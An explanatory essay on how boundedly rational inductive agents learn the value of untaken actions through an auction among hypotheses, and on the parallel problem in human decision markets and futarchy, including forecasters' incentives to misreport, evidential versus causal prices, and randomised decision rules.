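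With the two bills, the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" is correct whenever the agent tests it. The agent therefore never accumulates evidence against it, so its own estimate must be 1 from some day on. To avoid overestimating, it has to get 1 on average, so it takes the ten on all but a vanishing share of days. Neither condition refers to what an action the agent didn't take would have earned.

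Learning by optimism is useful when asking what an untaken option would have paid gives a troublesome answer. Suppose a deterministic agent can take a sure 0.5, or an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the 0.5, the other offer would apparently have paid 1, yet it pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. The agent always gets the predicted reward when it follows the hypothesis "take the sure option and get 0.5", so a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5.

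In bandit theory, this agent would have a regret of 0.5 each day, where regret is the best alternative's reward minus the agent's own. An agent can lower its regret by randomising, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that minimising regret can be the wrong aim. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent one-boxes with probability p. One-boxing yields 1/4 + p/2, and taking both boxes yields p/4 more. An agent that always takes both boxes therefore has no regret but gets only 0.25, while one that always one-boxes gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25.

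### The auction

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among its hypotheses each day. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. On day n, the ith hypothesis also gets an allowance of 1/(n · i²).

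Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first recommends the five and falsely promises 0.9. The second recommends the ten and promises 1. Both start with nothing and receive their allowance before each day's auction.

| Day | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.250 | five | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.375 | five | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.458 | five | 0.5 |
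| 4 | 0.883 | 0.521 | five | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.571 | five | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.613 | five | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.643 | 0.648 | ten | 1 |
| 8 | 0.768 | 1.000 | ten | 1 |

The first hypothesis loses money every time it wins, and by day 4 it can no longer afford to bid 0.9. On day 7 the second hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.648 and receives 1, which leaves it with 1. From then on it can always bid 1, pay 1 and get 1 back. The first hypothesis never bids more than 0.9, so the agent takes the ten every day.

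The wealthy trader's strategy doesn't work here. A hypothesis that predicts no reward for taking the ten has no effect, because the highest bid determines the action. To keep the agent taking the five, a wealthy hypothesis would have to outbid the one that recommends the ten, and it would lose up to 0.5 each time its bid won.

The auction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and no agent can avoid this completely. If the agent used no more computing time than its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, because testing it means taking the action it recommends. Like a diagonal action, the recommendation would always differ from the agent's choice.

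### Tests and exploration steps

Unlike an exploration step, a test happens because a hypothesis promises more than the agent would otherwise expect. In the auction, the hypothesis must also have the money to back its promise. If no hypothesis promises more for an action, the agent doesn't need to try it. The tests can also happen on entirely predictable days.

A predictor can therefore foresee a test. If the predictor puts the million in the closed box whenever the agent one-boxes, the hypothesis "one-box and get the million" is correct every time the agent tests it, and the agent learns to one-box. This argument doesn't cover Agent Simulates Predictor, because one-boxing on a given day doesn't guarantee that a weaker predictor predicted it.

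The fraction of days spent on tests can approach zero. Suppose one action yields 0.5, another yields nothing, and the first hypothesis on the list correctly promises 0.5 for the better action. It can bid 0.5 every day. The second hypothesis recommends the worthless action and promises 1. To win, it must bid more than 0.5, and it loses its whole bid because the action yields nothing. Its allowance for the first million days is about 3.6, enough for seven tests. Even if all the hypotheses after the first on an infinite list recommended the worthless action, their combined allowances over those million days would cover fewer than 50 tests. An agent that explored at a fixed rate of 5 percent would take the worthless action about 50,000 times in the same period.

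The definition limits only the average overestimate, so testing doesn't have to become rare. One of the agents that Oesterheld and colleagues construct for games tests hypotheses on a fixed share of days.

Optimism also doesn't make irreversible actions safer. A large enough class of hypotheses includes one that recommends a fatal action and promises a reward of 1 for it. As long as the agent's estimate stays below 1, the agent must eventually test this hypothesis. Like the standard problem for logical inductors, the theory counts only the current day's reward.

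Promises also correct for the bias that arises when an agent tests policies on unrepresentative days. Suppose an agent picks a number and receives it as its reward. On odd days it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and on even days 0.6 or 0.9. If it tests "take the larger number" only on odd days and "take the smaller number" only on even days, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. But a hypothesis that recommends the larger number can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days. Its promises always hold, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Random testing would also remove the bias, but promises remove it without randomness.

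### Lotteries and games

Suppose the agent can either bet on a distant binary digit of π or take a known amount that changes from day to day. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Calculating the digit would take far too long. A sensible agent would bet when the known amount is 0.3 and take the money when it is 0.6.

A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to do this. The hypothesis "take the known amount" always delivers the reward it promises. If the digits look random to the agent, the hypothesis "bet on the digit and get 0.49" delivers more than it promises in the long run, as do hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 or the known amount, whichever is higher, and its rewards must match them on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if an option's payoffs are random or pseudorandom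 and a fast program can compute their expected values, the agent's average reward is at least as high as the average of those values. The agent thus learns to choose good lotteries, although the definition doesn't mention expected utility.

In games, two boundedly rational inductive agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it can guarantee itself. The guaranteed amount is the highest reward an agent can be sure of getting from a fixed action, whatever the opponent does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees 1 point and mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, so the agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time.

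The proof constructs agents that usually cooperate. On a fixed share of days, one agent tries an action and the other responds with whatever hurts the first agent most. Defecting earns only 1 point in these tests, so the agent accumulates evidence against the hypothesis "defect and get 3 points" and can reject it on other days. In the standard result on cooperation in repeated games, players cooperate to avoid losses in later rounds, but these agents care only about the current round. The proof relies on agents whose tests and punishments are designed to fit together, so it doesn't show that two agents running separate auctions would learn to cooperate.

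Every such agent also gets at least its guaranteed amount on average. In matching pennies, that amount is zero because any fixed action can lose every time, so an agent that never wins can still satisfy the definition. If the agent can also choose to flip a coin the opponent can't foresee, the result on lotteries guarantees that it wins about half the time. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether these agents' frequencies of play converge to a Nash or correlated equilibrium.

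### Plans that last longer than a day

A later forum post, *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat. It credits the auction with solving the problem of untaken actions and tries to extend it to rewards that depend on several earlier decisions. If hypotheses bid for one action at a time, another bidder can win a crucial step in the middle of a plan and ruin the plan. The auction could instead sell a whole sequence of actions together with the reward it leads to. The designer then has to decide whether the winning bidder must sell the sequence if another bidder later offers more.

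If the owner of a plan can refuse to sell it, a hypothesis that is rich at the start can buy very long plans cheaply and use the steady income to keep out better ones. If the owner must sell, another bidder can take the profit from good outcomes and leave the owner with the bad ones. Suppose an action leads to a fair coin toss, and the reward is 15 after heads and 5 after tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the plan. After heads, a "hyena" buys the plan for slightly more than 10 and collects 15. After tails, it offers nothing. The sensible bidder now gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, so it can't afford to bid more than the average of 7.5, and an action worth only 8 could win the auction.

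The sensible bidder could protect itself by making its bid depend on the coin, but it would then have to keep track of many details that don't matter to its plan. The post also considers a separate prediction market that would supply accurate beliefs to the bidders, and would have to reward predictions that matter for the agent's decisions. But if this market is tied too closely to the auction, it may again fail to learn about actions the agent doesn't take.

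## The same trade-off in decision markets with human traders

Organisations can also use a market with human traders to make decisions. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such decision markets in 1999. People bet on the outcome of each option, the decision maker takes the option with the best price, and bets on the other options are void. Hanson uses the name futarchy for a form of government in which voters set the goals and decision markets determine which policies to use to achieve them.

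The void bets are conditional contracts like those in Garrabrant's example, so traders can again misprice an untaken option without losing money. Human traders may also profit from mispricing it deliberately.

### Talking down the better option

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B. The market puts A's chance of finishing the project on time at 60 percent and B's at 80 percent. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent.

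The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the manager hires B, so the correction to A's forecast is void and the expert earns nothing. But the expert can falsely claim that B's chance is only 65 percent. The manager then hires A, the expert is paid for improving A's forecast, and the claim about B is void.

Suppose the market uses the quadratic scoring rule, which makes honest reporting the best strategy in an ordinary prediction market. A forecast's score is twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. If each point is worth $100, raising A's forecast from 60 to 70 percent earns $14 if A finishes on time and loses $26 if A is late. The expert expects to gain 0.7 × $14 − 0.3 × $26 = $2 from the lie, which lowers the manager's chance of the project finishing on time by ten percentage points.

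An expert can even lose the reward for an honest correction because the correction changes the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but an expert knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects the error, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point.

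Othman and Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010. They showed that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best strategy for experts in a market.

### Prices that reflect the reason for a choice

Prices can mislead a decision maker even if nobody lies. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), Dynomight imagines that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, uses two markets in the company's shares to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think his replacement would be slightly better. They have also heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and would damage Tesla to hurt him. If she fired him, the rumour would probably be true, so the price conditional on firing him is low.

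Suppose that the shares are worth $100 each, that firing Musk would add $2, and that a vengeful chair would do $30 of other damage. Traders think there is a 10 percent chance that the rumour is true. They are sure Denholm will fire Musk if it is true, and think there is a 10 percent chance she will if it is false. If she fires him, the probability that the rumour is true is about 53 percent, so the price conditional on firing is about $86. The price conditional on keeping him is $100. Both prices are accurate conditional estimates, but an honest chair who followed them would keep Musk and forgo the $2 gain.

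This is the difference between evidential and causal estimates, which Dynomight illustrates with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and healthier in other ways, so researchers need a randomised trial to find out what the vitamin does.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest forecasts strictly better than all others if and only if every option always has a positive probability of being chosen. To see why this is necessary, suppose the manager will certainly not hire A. Two experts who disagree only about A then expect the same payment as each other for any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report what they believe.

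If every option does have a chance, the manager can divide each payment by the probability of the option that was taken. Suppose A's probability is 1 percent:

| | If the manager always hires A | If A's probability is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes on time | +$14 | +$1,400 |
| A finishes late | −$26 | −$2,600 |
| Expert's average gain from the correction | $2 | $2 |

The average in the last column includes the 99 percent of cases in which the manager hires B and the correction to A's forecast is void. The payment is 100 times as large but 100 times as rare, so the probability cancels out and the expert doesn't gain by changing who gets the job. Moving B's forecast from 80 to 65 percent now costs the expert $4.50 on average, whichever developer the manager is more likely to hire, so the lie turns an expected gain of $2 into an expected loss of $2.50.

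Hiring A by lottery on 1 percent of occasions lowers the average chance of a punctual project by only a tenth of a percentage point. But the manager has to be able to pay out $1,400 for a correction worth $2 on average, and the expert has to be able to lose $2,600. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest probability the manager can afford by dividing the largest possible payment, before scaling, by the budget. With $1,000 to spend, the manager must hire A at least 1.4 percent of the time, and with $140, at least 10 percent. If the probability can get arbitrarily close to zero, the possible loss has no limit. A manager who lowered the probability toward zero over many decisions, as in density-zero exploration, would need an ever larger budget.

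The manager must also be willing to follow the lottery when it picks the slower developer. Hiring that developer has no further benefit once the forecasts are in, and Chen and colleagues call a promise to do so "simply not credible behavior". They also note that contracts with changing payouts or large deposits are inconvenient. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the method to markets where people buy and sell contracts. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision markets with a random choice rule to bandit problems.

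### Learning less, but always taking the best option

Chen and colleagues (2014) show that a decision maker who doesn't randomise can still learn from a single expert which option is best. Their result covers a broad class of preferences, including wanting the highest expected value.

For example, the manager could ask the expert to recommend a developer and state that developer's chance of finishing on time. After hiring that developer, the manager draws a price at random between $0 and $1. If the price is below the stated chance, the expert buys a ticket at that price, and the ticket pays $1 if the project is on time. An expert who believes the chance is q does best by stating q, which earns q²/2 dollars on average. The expert therefore expects to gain 32 cents by recommending B and 24.5 cents by recommending A, so the expert recommends B and honestly reports 80 percent.

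This scheme randomises the price of a ticket instead of the hiring decision. The manager gets no reliable forecast for A, because the expert's payment doesn't depend on one. The scheme is enough for choosing a developer, but not for finding out how much better B is.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by making two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision maker takes the option with the best forecast from any of them. In the hiring example, one forecaster can't get B rejected by giving B a falsely low forecast if another still gives B 80 percent. The paper proves that this rule selects the decision maker's preferred option in every equilibrium, but not that forecasters will reach an equilibrium.

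Choosing borrowers by lottery would be hard to accept. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) proposes asking people how likely borrowers are to repay. The lender always chooses the borrowers who seem least likely to default, and honesty is still strictly best for the forecasters because they face enough uncertainty when they report.

Restrictions on what a score can use also limit tests of decision makers. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) includes an impossibility proof for a case with two options, where the score can depend on only one option's result.

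### The dispute over futarchy

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't turn conditional prices into causal ones. In the main example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel all bets on the other coin.

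A is the better choice, but B's contracts can be worth more. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price and the contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payment rule can fix this if bets are cancelled below some cutoff price. Two traders may agree about what happens above the cutoff but disagree about what would happen below it. They will then pay the same for a contract even though they have different beliefs about the option. Chen and colleagues use a similar argument to show that every option needs some chance of being chosen. In the comments, one reader objected that futarchy doesn't need every price to be right, as long as the best option has the highest price.

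Another reader argued that the person whose bid changes the decision has no reason to overpay. Someone who accidentally raises a coin's price from 40 to 51 cents, just enough to have it flipped, can't treat the high price as a sign that others know something, so they should sell. On this view, only the prices of options that probably won't win are unreliable. Dynomight agreed that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second.

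Bolton Bailey tried the example on the prediction site Manifold, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B's price rose to about 90 percent. The article calls this case artificial because the exact odds were public and Bailey revealed the answer just before the decision. It also reports a rock paper scissors match in which a market chose the moves against a player called Tumbles and won 4–3, though its author doubts that this was a meaningful test.

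Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are biased, but blames new information that arrives after traders set the prices and before someone decides. He would prevent this by announcing the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade.

A second version of Dynomight's example shows why the timing matters. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organiser reveals what coin B is. Before either happens, a buyer of B breaks even at about 74 cents, even if the buyer's own bid puts B ahead, because the revelation might come first and lead to a refund. B's price is therefore still too high if the market closes first. The mistake can also be much larger than one percentage point, since at these odds B's price would be above 60 cents even if its chance of being the heads coin were only 43 percent.

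Hanson's answer is to hold a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. If the decision follows immediately, this removes the bias that later information causes. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to investigate an option that has no chance of being chosen, and an expert who can change the decision can still understate the value of the better option.

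*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that traders can profit by betting on an organisation's general prospects through its choice of policy, while the organisation is harmed by the bad policies. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices as one piece of evidence, like observational statistics.

### Which decisions to randomise

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees that random decisions would work but thinks they seem expensive. One of his suggestions is to roll two dice and, if both show a one, toss a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders would bet on what happens if the coin decides. Each option has a 1 in 72 chance of being taken at random, so bets on it are void 71 times out of 72.

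Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes a market would otherwise approve. This avoids the most worrying mistakes, because keeping an existing policy is usually safer than adopting one the market has rejected. The random rejections give evidence about what happens without a change, but Hanson admits that estimates for adopted changes could still be biased.

A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. It seems they would for ordinary conditional contracts. If the market approves half of all proposals, only 1 in 21 rejections is random, so the price conditional on rejection mostly reflects proposals that the market turned down for a reason. Hanson avoids this by using dice to separate the random cases, and Chen and colleagues avoid it by giving more weight to rarer cases.

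### Traders with other things to do

The wealthy trader in a logical inductor has a fixed budget, so exploration can eventually ruin it. A person with a stake in the decision can keep covering losses with money from outside the market, as long as the decision is worth more to them than the bets cost. For example, a developer who wants the job can bid up their own price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes similar attacks by people who propose changes to a project that has its own tradable asset. They can make it look as though passing their proposal would raise the asset's price, without creating matching value. Some of the defences require human reviewers.

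People also have other uses for their money. In a discussion of *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, a commenter wondered why anyone would correct a price of 10 percent to 5 percent if the bet will probably be void. Suppose an option has a 1 percent chance of being taken, and a trader spends $100 on contracts that cost 50 cents and are certain to pay $1 if the option is taken. The average profit is $1, whereas the same $100 would earn $4 in a year in a savings account at 4 percent. Scaling the payments doesn't necessarily help. The expert in the hiring example might have to deposit $2,600 for a year to earn $2 on average, and would give up $104 in interest. Traders in a logical inductor have no interest to give up, and their profits count in full however late they arrive.

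Human decision makers have an easier way to be unpredictable, which is to publish the odds and roll dice in front of everyone. Unlike a diagonal action, the dice are unpredictable to every trader, and their odds are exact, so the decision makers can scale the payments correctly.

But a public lottery works only if the person making the decision agrees to it. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* wanted to know how likely Apple would be to win if it sued them. They could open a market on the question, but they couldn't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.
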